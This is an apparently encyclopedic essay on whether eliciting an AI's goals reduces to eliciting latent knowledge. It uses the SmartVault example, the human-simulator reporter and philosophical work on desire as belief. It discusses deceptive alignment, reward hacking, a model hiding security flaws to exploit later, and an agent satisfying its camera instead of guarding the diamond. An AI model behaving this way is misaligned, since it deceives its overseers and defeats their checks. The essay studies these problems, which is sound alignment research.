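# Does eliciting an AI system's goals reduce to eliciting its latent knowledge?

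## Learning what an AI system knows and learning what it wants

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding a training method that makes an AI system honestly report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Latent knowledge is information about its situation that the system represents and uses but does not report by default. ELK is a problem in AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

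Alignment researchers also want to know what a system is trying to bring about. The argument that ELK already covers this relies on several undefended assumptions. The argument is that a capable system presumably knows its own goals, so a method that draws out what it knows should draw out its goals too, without the need for a separate method.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues describe an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but an AI system operates the actuators because the useful sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. The system's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions. A search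 procedure tries many sequences on the predictor, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate most highly.

Some sequences of actions swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The search selects such a sequence because people would rate the predicted footage highly, even if no one designed the AI to be malicious. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's AI.

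In such a case the predictor seems to contain the information that the owner lacks. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after a complicated chain of events, and it could hardly have done so without representing, somewhere in its computation, that the camera had stopped showing the room. But it outputs only video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation about what is happening to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter were honest, people could reject every plan for which it answered "no" to that question, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

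The reporter has to learn from labels, which are questions paired with answers known to be correct. People can label only events they understand, so the obvious training method uses simple episodes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for a person to spot. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these episodes will also answer honestly in episodes that nobody can follow.

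Two very different reporters would pass this training. To compare them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human judge each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The two networks use different variables. The human's might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

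The direct translator works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and sets the human's location variable to match. The human simulator uses only the action sequence and the footage, including the footage the predictor expects. It reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

For each episode $x$, $t(x)$ is the answer that the predictor's own representation supports, and $h(x)$ is the answer a human judge would give. The direct translator outputs $t(x)$ and the human simulator outputs $h(x)$. Human judges provide all the training labels, so every label is an $h(x)$. In the simple episodes the judge and the predictor are both right, so $t(x) = h(x)$ throughout the training set. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have what Christiano and colleagues call "identical loss", where loss is the measure of error that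 training reduces, so the loss does not favour the honest reporter, the direct translator. If the judge mislabels even one training episode, the human simulator reproduces the error and scores better than a direct translator that answered correctly.

Their answers differ only when a plan fools the camera. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. With the human simulator, the search can again select plans that deceive the owner.

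Much of the 2021 report describes attempts to break this tie and a case in which each one fails. One attempt penalises complicated reporters, because looking up where the diamond is should be simpler than simulating a human mind. This stops working when the predictor is so large, and describes the world so differently from us, that translating its description is more complicated than simulating a human. The report deliberately sets a strict standard, under which a method fails if its critics can describe one plausible system for which it might produce the wrong reporter. Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard exists.

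The human simulator is a precise version of a failure that Christiano had worried about in a 2020 essay on "inaccessible information". A model that predicts what Alice will say next may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, because that picture improves its predictions. Anyone can check the predictions against what Alice says next, but there is no such check on the picture. *Introduction to inaccessible information* explains that training the model to describe the picture may only teach it to give whatever description its trainers find most convincing.

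Some evidence suggests that real language models have knowledge they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. However, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still uses the contrast between direct translator and human simulator, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, October 2026) still lists ELK among the key problems of AI safety. Finke also found that the models researchers had built for testing solutions fell short in several respects.

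### An agent with two possible goals

Whether the diamond is in the vault is a world question, meaning that it asks about a fact outside the system. Christiano and colleagues chose such questions on purpose. They point out that facts about the camera and the diamond are easy to talk about, in contrast to "claims about what the AI is 'trying' to do". A goal question asks about the latter, that is, what the system is trying to bring about.

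The designers of the SmartVault as first described don't need to elicit its goal, because they wrote the search procedure themselves and can read off what it looks for. Suppose instead that a single vault agent, whose goal can't be read off in this way, replaces the predictor and the search. It operates the actuators directly and has learned to do so by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward whenever a person who looks at the footage approves of the result. According to Christiano and colleagues, the ELK problem carries over to such systems "almost verbatim". After training, the vault agent defends the vault very well.

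An AI system trained to guard a diamond may have the goal of keeping it safe, or equally the goal of making the camera show a diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. Training episodes in which the diamond is safe and people approve, however many there are, cannot distinguish a system that has learned to keep the diamond safe from one that has learned to make people think it is, because both goals lead to the same actions as long as the camera is accurate.

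| Situation | If the agent wants the diamond safe | If the agent wants a diamond on camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief breaks in and the camera is working | It stops the thief | It stops the thief |
| A thief covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond | It stops the thief | It has no reason to stop the thief |
| The camera fails while the diamond is safe | It has no reason to act | It restores a picture of the diamond, real or fake |

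If all the training episodes resemble the top row, the agent's record does not show which goal it has. Friedl and colleagues formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when both goals have the same optimal policies under every set of conditions used in training. A training method that does not favour any one of several equally capable agents may then produce an agent with either goal. An agent with the wrong goal will pursue it just as skilfully once conditions change.

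The ambiguity about the agent's goal is separate from the ambiguity about the reporter, though the two are similar and easy to confuse. An agent that wants only the picture could have an honest reporter attached to it. A goal question would be most useful in that case, because the reporter's answer would reveal what the agent wants. A human simulator attached to the same agent would give the answer of a person who had watched the training episodes, presumably that the agent protects the diamond. It would give the same answer about an agent that really did want to protect the diamond.

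If an honest reporter can reveal whether each plan leaves the diamond in place, there may be no need to ask about goals in the original SmartVault. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to world questions would let people reject the bad plans without learning anything else about the AI's mental state, and they sketch a larger scheme for using such answers to guide powerful systems. But each world question covers only one plan, and someone has to ask it before the plan goes ahead. With an answer to the goal question, the owner would know what to expect in the lower rows of the table before either situation came up.

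That kind of foresight matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid being modified, then pursues some other goal when it gets the chance. *Introduction to inaccessible information* classes both the system's real objective and the fact that it is deceiving its trainers as inaccessible information. On this view, the system contains its objective just as the predictor contains the knowledge that the camera was doctored, and both need the same kind of extraction.

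Christiano and colleagues come close to this view. They expected the techniques needed to solve ELK to apply directly to deceptive alignment, since both problems require a way to prefer an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training score. This is a weaker claim than saying that solving ELK would also solve the problem of finding out a system's goals, because similar techniques can solve two problems that each still need separate work.

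### The argument for a reduction

The stronger claim is that eliciting goals reduces to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in the computer science sense of the word. Problem A reduces to problem B if any solution to B, with modest extra work, also solves A. For example, finding the median of a list of numbers reduces to sorting the list, because the median can be read off the middle of the sorted list. Christiano and colleagues use the word in much the same way when they discuss a system that contains smaller models with their own knowledge. They describe ELK for the large model as "reduced" to two smaller instances of ELK.

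For goals, modest extra work would include wording the question clearly and deciding what counts as "trying" in borderline cases. It would not include collecting a second large set of labels, this time about goals, or inventing a new training method. A reduction leaves open how hard ELK is. Eliciting goals could reduce to ELK even if nobody ever solves ELK, just as finding the median would reduce to sorting even if nobody knew how to sort.

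Put in full, the argument that eliciting goals reduces to ELK has four premises.

1. There is a fact about what the system is trying to do.
2. The system has latent knowledge of that fact.
3. A solution to ELK must answer goal questions as honestly as it answers world questions.
4. Evidence that a method works on world questions is evidence that it works on goal questions.

The conclusion is that eliciting a system's goals needs nothing beyond ELK.

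For the vault agent, premise 1 means that the agent already has one of the two goals before any thief arrives with a photograph. Someone could deny this by arguing that training determined what the agent does while the camera works, and that perhaps nothing inside the agent determines anything beyond that. The question of which goal it has would then have no correct answer for a reporter to find.

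Premise 2 draws its appeal from a parallel with the predictor. The predictor could not have forecast the doctored footage without registering the tampering. In the same way, one might think, an agent could not steer so dependably towards an outcome without registering which outcome it is steering towards. The argument needs this premise because ELK promises honesty and nothing more. An honest answer says what the system believes, whereas a truthful answer says what is so. Friedl and colleagues make the difference exact. Let $M^A$ be the system's own model of the world, and let $o$ be the information it has when it answers. Then the answer $y$ to a question about some variable $Y$ is honest if

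$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o)$$

for every possible answer $\hat{y}$. In other words, $y$ is the system's own best guess. The answer is truthful if $Y$ really does equal $y$. Now suppose that the vault agent steers towards the picture while its model of itself describes a guardian of the diamond. An honest reporter would pass on the description, and the owner would be none the wiser.

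Premise 3 concerns what should count as a solution to ELK. Suppose a method gives honest answers to even obscure questions about diamonds, doors and cameras, but gives plausible, made-up answers to questions about the agent's aims. Under premise 3, that method has not solved ELK. Whether it has depends on what a solution was supposed to deliver, and Christiano and colleagues wrote their working criteria for knowledge with facts "out there" in the world in mind.

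The first three premises would already give a reduction in principle, since someone with a complete solution to ELK could ask the vault agent what it wants and believe the reply. But developers will only ever have a method that has passed some tests, and those tests will mostly be world questions, because people can check the answers. Premise 4 would entitle developers to extend their confidence in the method to the goal question. Without it, the reduction could be true but useless, because nobody could tell a method that solves ELK from one that handles only the part people know how to test.

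### Why the answer matters

Developers of advanced AI systems need grounds for trusting them, and one obvious source is what the systems themselves say. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats ELK as a challenge to every safety case that rests on honesty, because if a capable model's outputs need not reflect its internal beliefs, guarantees about the outputs give no assurance about what the model knows or intends. The paper groups knowledge and intention together, as though one solution would work for both. If the four premises hold, the same solution would work for both, and work on questions about the world, where progress is comparatively easy to measure, would count in full as work on goals.

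Finke offers an example closer to present practice than a vault. A company uses a model to scan code for security flaws, and the model withholds some of the flaws it finds so that it can exploit them later. "Is there a flaw in this file?" is a world question, and an engineer can eventually check the answer with enough work. "Are you withholding findings, and what for?" is a goal question. If the company could get an honest answer to it, the company would learn something about every file the model will ever scan. If eliciting goals doesn't reduce to eliciting latent knowledge, the company might have a method with an excellent record on the first question but no good reason to trust the answers it gets to the second.

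Asking a model about its goals is not enough, at least with the models that researchers have tried. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports the results of asking two models 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and trained behaviours. One model had a known hidden objective. The other, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was an ordinary language model that nobody had given one. The ordinary model made false confessions on 4 of the 22 questions, including a confession to having a hidden objective. Llama-3.3 is an old model by now and 22 questions are few, but the result shows that a confession can be as uninformative as a denial. If the vault agent told its owner "I only want the picture", the owner would still have to find out whether that answer came from anything the agent knows.

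## What a goal is, and whether it could be a belief

If the vault agent tells its owner "I only want the picture", that answer can be true or false only if some fact about the agent makes it so. Premise 1 of the argument for a reduction assumes there is such a fact. But researchers use the word "goal" for at least four different things, and a reporter would have much less to report about some of them than about others.

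### Four things people call a goal

A represented goal is a target that a system encodes and uses when it chooses actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a strict version with three conditions. The system must internally represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represent which actions would lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both representations to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which is its goal. A conventional chess program clearly meets these conditions. It represents the board, works out which positions each move could lead to, and picks the move leading to the positions that its evaluation function scores highest. A programmer can read the evaluation function in the program's code, so there is a fact about the program's goal for a reporter to state.

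A thermostat set to 70 degrees is a borderline case. It compares the current temperature with a target, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it plausible that a thermostat has a goal in an undemanding sense that doesn't require a mind. But it fails the test that Ngo and colleagues set, because it switches the heating on when the reading is below the setting, without representing what the heating will do. A reporter could still state the target as a fact, since anyone can read it off the dial.

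An as-if goal is a target that people ascribe to a system because it makes sense of the system's behaviour, whether or not anything inside encodes it. Suppose the chess program usually trades pieces when it is ahead. Its opponents will say that it wants a simple endgame, and they will predict its moves rather well on that basis. But the program makes the trades only because they lead to positions that its evaluation function scores higher, and nothing in its code represents simplicity as a target. A reporter could state the fact that the program usually trades when ahead, and "It is trying to simplify" is just another way of describing the same pattern.

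If the vault agent has only an as-if goal, "it wants the diamond safe" and "it wants a diamond on camera" fit its training record equally well. One may still describe the agent better, because its weights presumably determine what it would do if a thief covered the lens with a photograph. That would be a fact about the agent's dispositions, and might not correspond to any target inside it.

Training might also leave the agent with a bundle of habits. Perhaps it locks the door when a motion sensor trips, sounds the alarm when glass breaks and re-aims the camera when the picture drifts. Together, these habits could defeat every thief it met in training. When someone tapes a photograph to the lens, some of the habits will operate and others won't, and the result need not favour either the diamond or the picture. The correct answer to which one this agent wants is "neither". If its owner allowed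 only "the diamond" or "the picture" as answers, even a perfectly honest reporter would have to give a false one.

Chalmers raises a similar possibility about language models. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the model is being sycophantic. This doesn't show that the model has the goal of being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that the pattern may correspond to a character trait, and that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

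It can be hard to tell by watching an agent whether it has a target or a habit. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent received rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting another key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected keys competently, although it no longer needed most of them. A target of holding many keys would explain what it did, but so would a habit of heading for the nearest key. Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question how far existing systems trained in this way plan towards represented goals.

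Lastly, people sometimes use "goal" for an instruction in the prompt. The prompt of a language model that runs the vault may include the line "Guard the diamond". There is a fact about what the instruction is, but the owner wrote it and doesn't need a reporter to find it out. The owner doesn't know how the model interpreted it. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses one way text in a prompt can become something like a represented goal. When a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, some models form an internal representation of the task, called a function vector, which causes them to carry it out. Turning a thermostat's dial both gives the instruction and sets the target, but a language model's representation of its task can differ from the instruction it was given. A model instructed to guard the diamond might represent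 its task as satisfying whoever checks the footage.

Premise 1 is therefore partly an empirical claim. It is true of the vault agent if reinforcement learning produced a target that the agent plans towards, and false, at least as the owner would naturally understand it, if training produced only habits. For language models, the evidence is mixed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that these models represent the world according to all the leading theories of representation. They are less sure that the models have desires, which require stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive, and think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals.

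### The same content, believed or wanted

Even when a system does have a represented goal, the content of the representation doesn't show whether it is a goal or a belief. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as that the diamond is safe. Two systems might both represent that a war breaks out, one because it believes this has happened and the other because it is trying to bring it about. Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know the attitude as well as the proposition. He proposes working towards "thought logging", a method that would use the computational facts about an AI system to produce a running list of its attitudes.

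His sample log is for a chess-playing system. The log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a credence (degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.8. It then records the goal of moving the queen to f8, and finally the move. Winning appears once as something the system wants and once as something it expects if it moves the queen there. Without the labels "goal" and "judge", a reader couldn't tell whether the system was about to play the move or avoid it.

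To tell a goal from a belief, we can turn to theories of mental content, which mostly rely on two kinds of principle that Chalmers calls information and use. By the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which for an AI system might be its training conditions. By the use principle, a state's content depends on what the state causes. The classic use principle for desire is roughly that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

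Goals and beliefs can be separate in a simple design that Ngo and colleagues describe. The agent has a learned dynamics model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It also has a learned reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, which predicts how much reward a state will earn. The agent uses the dynamics model to predict each plan's outcome and the reward model to choose among the plans.

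If the vault agent were built like this, its reward model would carry information about what people approve of. Considered only as information, the reward model's output is a forecast, and so looks like a belief. But it also works as a goal, because the agent picks whichever plan gets the highest forecast. The same forecast could exist elsewhere in the network without influencing the choice of plan, perhaps only helping the agent answer questions about its trainers, and there it would be only a belief. A researcher who knew what both states carry information about would still not know which one the agent used to choose its plan. This is one reason why, as Chalmers remarks, the usual techniques for reading beliefs from a network's activity don't obviously extend to goals.

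### When several interpretations fit

The use principle for desire refers to the system's beliefs, so anyone who applies it to behaviour must infer both its beliefs and its desires. Suppose the vault agent stands by while a thief tapes up a photograph and walks off with the diamond. The agent may know that the diamond is gone and care only about the picture, or it may care about the diamond and believe, because of the photograph, that it is still there. The agent would do nothing under either combination of belief and desire.

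Donald Davidson took up this problem in the 1970s, asking how an interpreter starting from scratch could work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. He concluded, as W. V. Quine had before him, that the evidence might never single out one interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this as an objection to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, and there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover.

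Decision theory has a precise version of the same difficulty. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, a probability function represents an agent's beliefs and a value function represents its desires. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that several different pairs of functions can represent the same agent equally well. Some of this variation is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the pairs can differ in their probabilities as well as their values.

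One reply is that interpreters of AI systems can use more than behaviour. David Lewis, answering Davidson in 1974, imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter of an AI system start from the computational facts, including the system's weights, internal activity and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. These facts could settle the case of the thief. If the agent's internal activity registers that the diamond has left the room, and the agent uses that information elsewhere in its planning, the photograph did not fool it.

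According to the abstract, one can avoid this problem either by rejecting the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, or by defending constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. Chalmers notes that many theories now combine information with use, because theories based on use alone tend to leave a lot undetermined.

Internal evidence can also be ambiguous, though. Friedman and Duede give the example of acceptance, which is treating something as true for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. A state that merely encodes acceptance could guide a system's behaviour in much the same way as a belief. People tell the two apart by changing the stakes or the context, because acceptance varies with these and belief is not supposed to. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to test a system's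 behaviour in many settings as well as look inside it.

None of this guarantees a single correct interpretation, but the vault's owner may not need one. If two surviving interpretations disagree about what the agent would do when a thief covers the lens, some possible observation would distinguish them. If they agree about every such case, it matters little which one the owner adopts. The objection is serious for anyone who wants a complete and unique log of an AI system's thoughts, but less serious for premise 1, as long as the goal question is about differences that would eventually show up in the agent's behavior.

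### Two agents with the same beliefs

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match desires. Sobel and Copp (2001) criticise this as a definition in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, but they credit Elizabeth Anscombe with a useful illustration. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical, but if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, he should change what is in the basket, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list.

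Because the two attitudes have different functions, agents can have all the same beliefs about the world and still want different things. Suppose two vault agents face the thief with the photograph. Fighting the thief off will probably save the diamond but might knock the camera down. Both agents assign the following probabilities.

| Plan | Diamond stays safe | Camera shows a diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
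| Fight off the thief | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stand by | 0.02 | 0.99 |

An agent that cares only about the diamond fights, because 0.90 is higher than 0.02, while an agent that cares only about the picture stands by, because 0.99 is higher than 0.90. If each had an honest reporter, the two reporters would give the same answers to every world question, including questions about what would happen under each plan, so you couldn't tell which agent was which even from a complete list of these answers.

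In the design that Ngo and colleagues describe, an engineer could produce such a pair by copying the dynamics model and giving each copy a different reward model. Better knowledge of the world wouldn't make the two agents' goals more alike. Ngo and colleagues observe that improving the dynamics model can make matters worse when the reward model is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

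A defender of the reduction could object that the list left out the relevant beliefs. Perhaps the agent guarding the diamond believes that keeping it safe would be good, and the other agent doesn't. If a desire is just a belief that something would be good, then a full list of an agent's beliefs would include its goals. Premise 2 would then need no separate defence, because any system with a goal would have the corresponding belief.

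### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1988, reprinted in 1999) sets out to refute the idea that desires are beliefs of this kind. Lewis was defending a view associated with David Hume, that only desire moves us to act and belief merely shows us how to get what we want. His opponent imagines you voting on which of two job candidates your department should hire. Neiss is an old friend and pleasant company. Meane is neither, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring the better philosopher would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that you do desire to hire the best candidate, even though you feel no enthusiasm for it.

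The opponent can reply that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief about what would be good. Lewis turned that suggestion into an equation. Let $C(A)$ be a rational agent's credence in a proposition $A$, and let $V(A)$ be how desirable the agent finds $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $A^\circ$, pronounced "A halo", be the proposition that $A$ would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every $A$ and every rational state of mind,

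$$V(A) = C(A^\circ).$$

The rest of the argument needs a rule for calculating desirability. Jeffrey's theory supplies one, in which the desirability of $A$ is the average value of the possible worlds where $A$ is true, with each world weighted by how likely it is given $A$:

$$V(A) = \sum_w C(w \mid A)\,u(w).$$

Here $u(w)$ is the value the agent places on the complete world $w$, and this value stays the same as the agent learns more. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) sets out the simpler version of the proof, from Lewis's second paper on the subject (1996), roughly as follows.

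1. The agent learns that $A$ is true and nothing else. It updates by the standard Bayesian rule, so its new credence in any proposition $X$ is $C_A(X) = C(X \mid A)$.
2. The desirability of $A$ does not change. It depended only on credences given $A$, and conditioning on $A$ a second time makes no difference to them. So $V_A(A) = V(A)$. This step is known as invariance.
3. The thesis also applies to the agent's new state of mind, so $V_A(A) = C_A(A^\circ) = C(A^\circ \mid A)$.
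4. Joining these equations together gives $C(A^\circ) = V(A) = V_A(A) = C(A^\circ \mid A)$.

So $A^\circ$ must be probabilistically independent of $A$. Learning whether $A$ is true must never change the agent's confidence that $A$ would be good. The thesis fails because this independence would have to hold in every rational state of mind, including any that the agent might reach by learning something new, and it does not.

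Let $A$ be the proposition that the diamond stays in the vault tonight. The agent doesn't know whether the diamond will stay or whether its staying would be good, and gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. A reliable informant who knows both answers then says only that the diamond will stay, its staying would be good, or both. This rules out one combination, and the agent raises its credence in each of the other three to 1/3.

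| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays, and its staying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The diamond stays, and its staying would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The diamond goes, and its staying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The diamond goes, and its staying would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the message, $C(A^\circ)$ is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The credence that the diamond's staying would be good, given that it stays, is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so independence holds. After the message, $C(A^\circ)$ is 2/3, because the diamond's staying would be good in two of the three remaining possibilities. But $C(A^\circ \mid A)$ is still 1/2, because the message ruled out none of the possibilities in which the diamond stays. The thesis therefore implies that the agent should now desire that the diamond stay to degree 2/3, while steps 2 and 3 imply that the degree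 should be 1/2.

Williams notes that the proof works for any numbers that give all four combinations some positive initial credence, and that the thesis would hardly be worth saving if it required ruling one of them out. Requiring only that desire and belief be nearly equal or proportional doesn't help much either. As Hájek and Pettit point out, updates of this kind can make the two differ greatly, in either direction.

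### Ways around the proof

The following year, Huw Price (1989) replied to Lewis in *Defending desire-as-belief*. He replaced the original equation with one on which the desirability of $A$ equals the credence that $A$ would be good *given that $A$ is true*, or $V(A) = C(A^\circ \mid A)$. In the example this is 1/2 both before and after the message, so the contradiction disappears. According to Campbell's (2017) reconstruction in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis responded that Price's equation amounts to $V(A) = C(G \mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If $G$ is the same for everybody, then all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. Lewis had no proof against that view, but he had been trying to refute a different one, which allowed two rational agents with the same evidence to have different desires.

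Campbell thinks the response fails because each agent could have its own version of $G$. The equation would then mean that every agent measures outcomes by some proposition, but not necessarily the same one. This is a reasonable point, and it fits the two vault agents, since $G$ is "the diamond is safe" for one and "the camera shows a diamond" for the other. But it doesn't support the reduction, because the two agents have the same credences, including the same credence in each version of $G$ given each plan. An owner who knew all of these credences would still have to find out which proposition was playing the role of $G$ for a given agent, and that means finding out the agent's goal.

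Campbell also objects to Lewis's proof directly. He argues that if the original thesis is true, the credence in $A^\circ$ must really be a conditional credence, in which case independence can never fail and the table of four possibilities misdescribes the agent. He acknowledges that Lewis could appeal to his own 1976 results, which were meant to show that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence in this way. Campbell considers those results controversial. If they hold, his defense preserves the equation but leaves no ordinary proposition for the agent to believe.

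Hájek and Pettit found a different gap in Lewis's proof, which holds the proposition $A^\circ$ fixed while the agent's credences change. On some theories of ethics, the content of "A is good" depends on the speaker's state of mind. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, someone who calls a thing good is expressing the belief that they approve of it. If the agent's attitudes change when it gets the informant's message, "A is good" may express a new proposition, and the agent's credence in it can still match the agent's desire. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, since for almost any degree of desire, the agent will believe some proposition to the same degree. Hájek and Pettit respond that a theory such as subjectivism gives a principled reason to choose one proposition over the rest.

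For an AI system, this may be the most interesting reply, because it changes what the belief is about. If "a diamond on camera would be good" means "I approve of a diamond on camera", the belief that matches the desire is about the agent's own attitude, and it is true only if the agent already has that attitude.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the content of "good" fixed and restrict what the agent can learn. They treat each possible world as a pair of states, a non-evaluative one covering all the physical facts and an evaluative one covering all the facts about what is good. The agent's credence in a world is the product of its credences in the two states. If the agent learns only non-evaluative facts, such as where the diamond is, its evaluative beliefs never change. Independence then holds, and the thesis is consistent for non-evaluative propositions. The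 informant's message broke independence because it mixed the two kinds of fact.

If the agent really can learn such things, Bradley and List say, there is no reason to accept invariance, the second step of the proof. They imagine judging athletes by their results in a decathlon. If we are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers, we may prefer a standard of athleticism that favours the high jump. If we then learn that we will do well in the 100 metres after all, we might prefer one that favours sprinting. When facts about what will happen are correlated with facts about what is good, it is unsurprising that learning one changes how we evaluate the other. Williams similarly doubts whether a rational agent could coherently learn every update that the mathematics allows.

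A more radical objection is that Lewis was never entitled to assume invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that in Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that the agent already has is worth nothing, so as $A$ becomes certain its desirability should become neutral. Lewis's formula gives the opposite result because it holds the value of each world fixed and lets the neutral point move. Even without assuming invariance, though, they refute every version of the thesis on which things are simply good or not good. They defend a version with many levels of goodness, in which the content of propositions about value can change, much as Hájek and Pettit suggested.

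A weaker thesis, from Broome (1991), *Desire, belief and expectation*, is that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Broome showed that it is consistent with decision theory and thought that followers of Hume could accept it as readily as their opponents. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that this thesis too can hold only in trivial cases if three other reasonable conditions hold.

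Desire as belief fails in its simplest version, which has a fixed proposition, two levels of goodness and no limits on what the agent can learn, but more careful versions might hold. Even these would be of limited help in finding out what an AI system wants because, as Bradley and Stefánsson stress, they are theses about ideally rational agents. A person can believe that something would be good and not want it, and the way developers train AI systems does not guarantee that a system's desires will match its beliefs about what is good.

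### Having a desire and believing that one has it

The reduction does not need the claim that desires are beliefs. Let $D$ be the proposition "I am trying to keep a diamond on camera". It describes the vault agent, and it is true or false just as a proposition about the camera or the door is. The agent can have any credence in $D$, and Lewis's theorem allows that credence to be both high and correct. The theorem concerns an equation between how much an agent wants something and how confident it is that the thing would be good. A belief about one's own desire need not satisfy that equation. For example, someone can be almost certain that they have a slight preference for tea.

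In a thought log of the kind Chalmers proposes, the desire and the belief would be separate entries, such as "Goal: the camera shows a diamond" and "Judge (credence 0.95): my goal is that the camera shows a diamond". Either entry could appear without the other, because an agent could have the goal without representing itself as having it, or could mistakenly believe that it has the goal. An honest reporter answers from what the system believes, so its answer to a question about the system's goal would come from the second entry.

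## Whether having a goal involves knowing it

An honest reporter can reveal the vault agent's goal only if the agent has a true belief about that goal. Premise 2 is that it does. This would follow if minds were self-intimating, meaning that anyone in a mental state automatically knew about it. In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne finds that idea extremely implausible. He describes Pam, who has her new officemate's name on the tip of her tongue. She already believes that the name is Andy, since otherwise nothing would explain why she recalls it later on the train home, but she is not yet in a position to know that she believes it. If a belief can go unnoticed in this way, a goal presumably can too, so premise 2 needs arguments specifically about goals.

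To compare the arguments, suppose that training gave the vault agent a represented goal of keeping a diamond on camera. A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and leaves with the diamond while the agent stands by. The owner then asks a perfectly honest reporter what the agent was trying to do.

### Knowing what one is doing

People walking to the shops know where they are going without having to observe themselves. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) called this non-observational knowledge. We have it of some of our own movements and sometimes of their causes, as when someone explains what made them jump. People whose muscles jerk as they fall asleep know in this way that they moved, but they can't know the cause in the same way.

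The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains Anscombe's idea that someone acting intentionally, for a reason, knows what they are doing and knows an explanation of it that cites the reason. They can therefore answer when asked "Why are you doing that?" The knowledge need not be conscious. If the vault agent acts for reasons in this sense, the honest reporter would reply, "I was keeping a diamond on camera."

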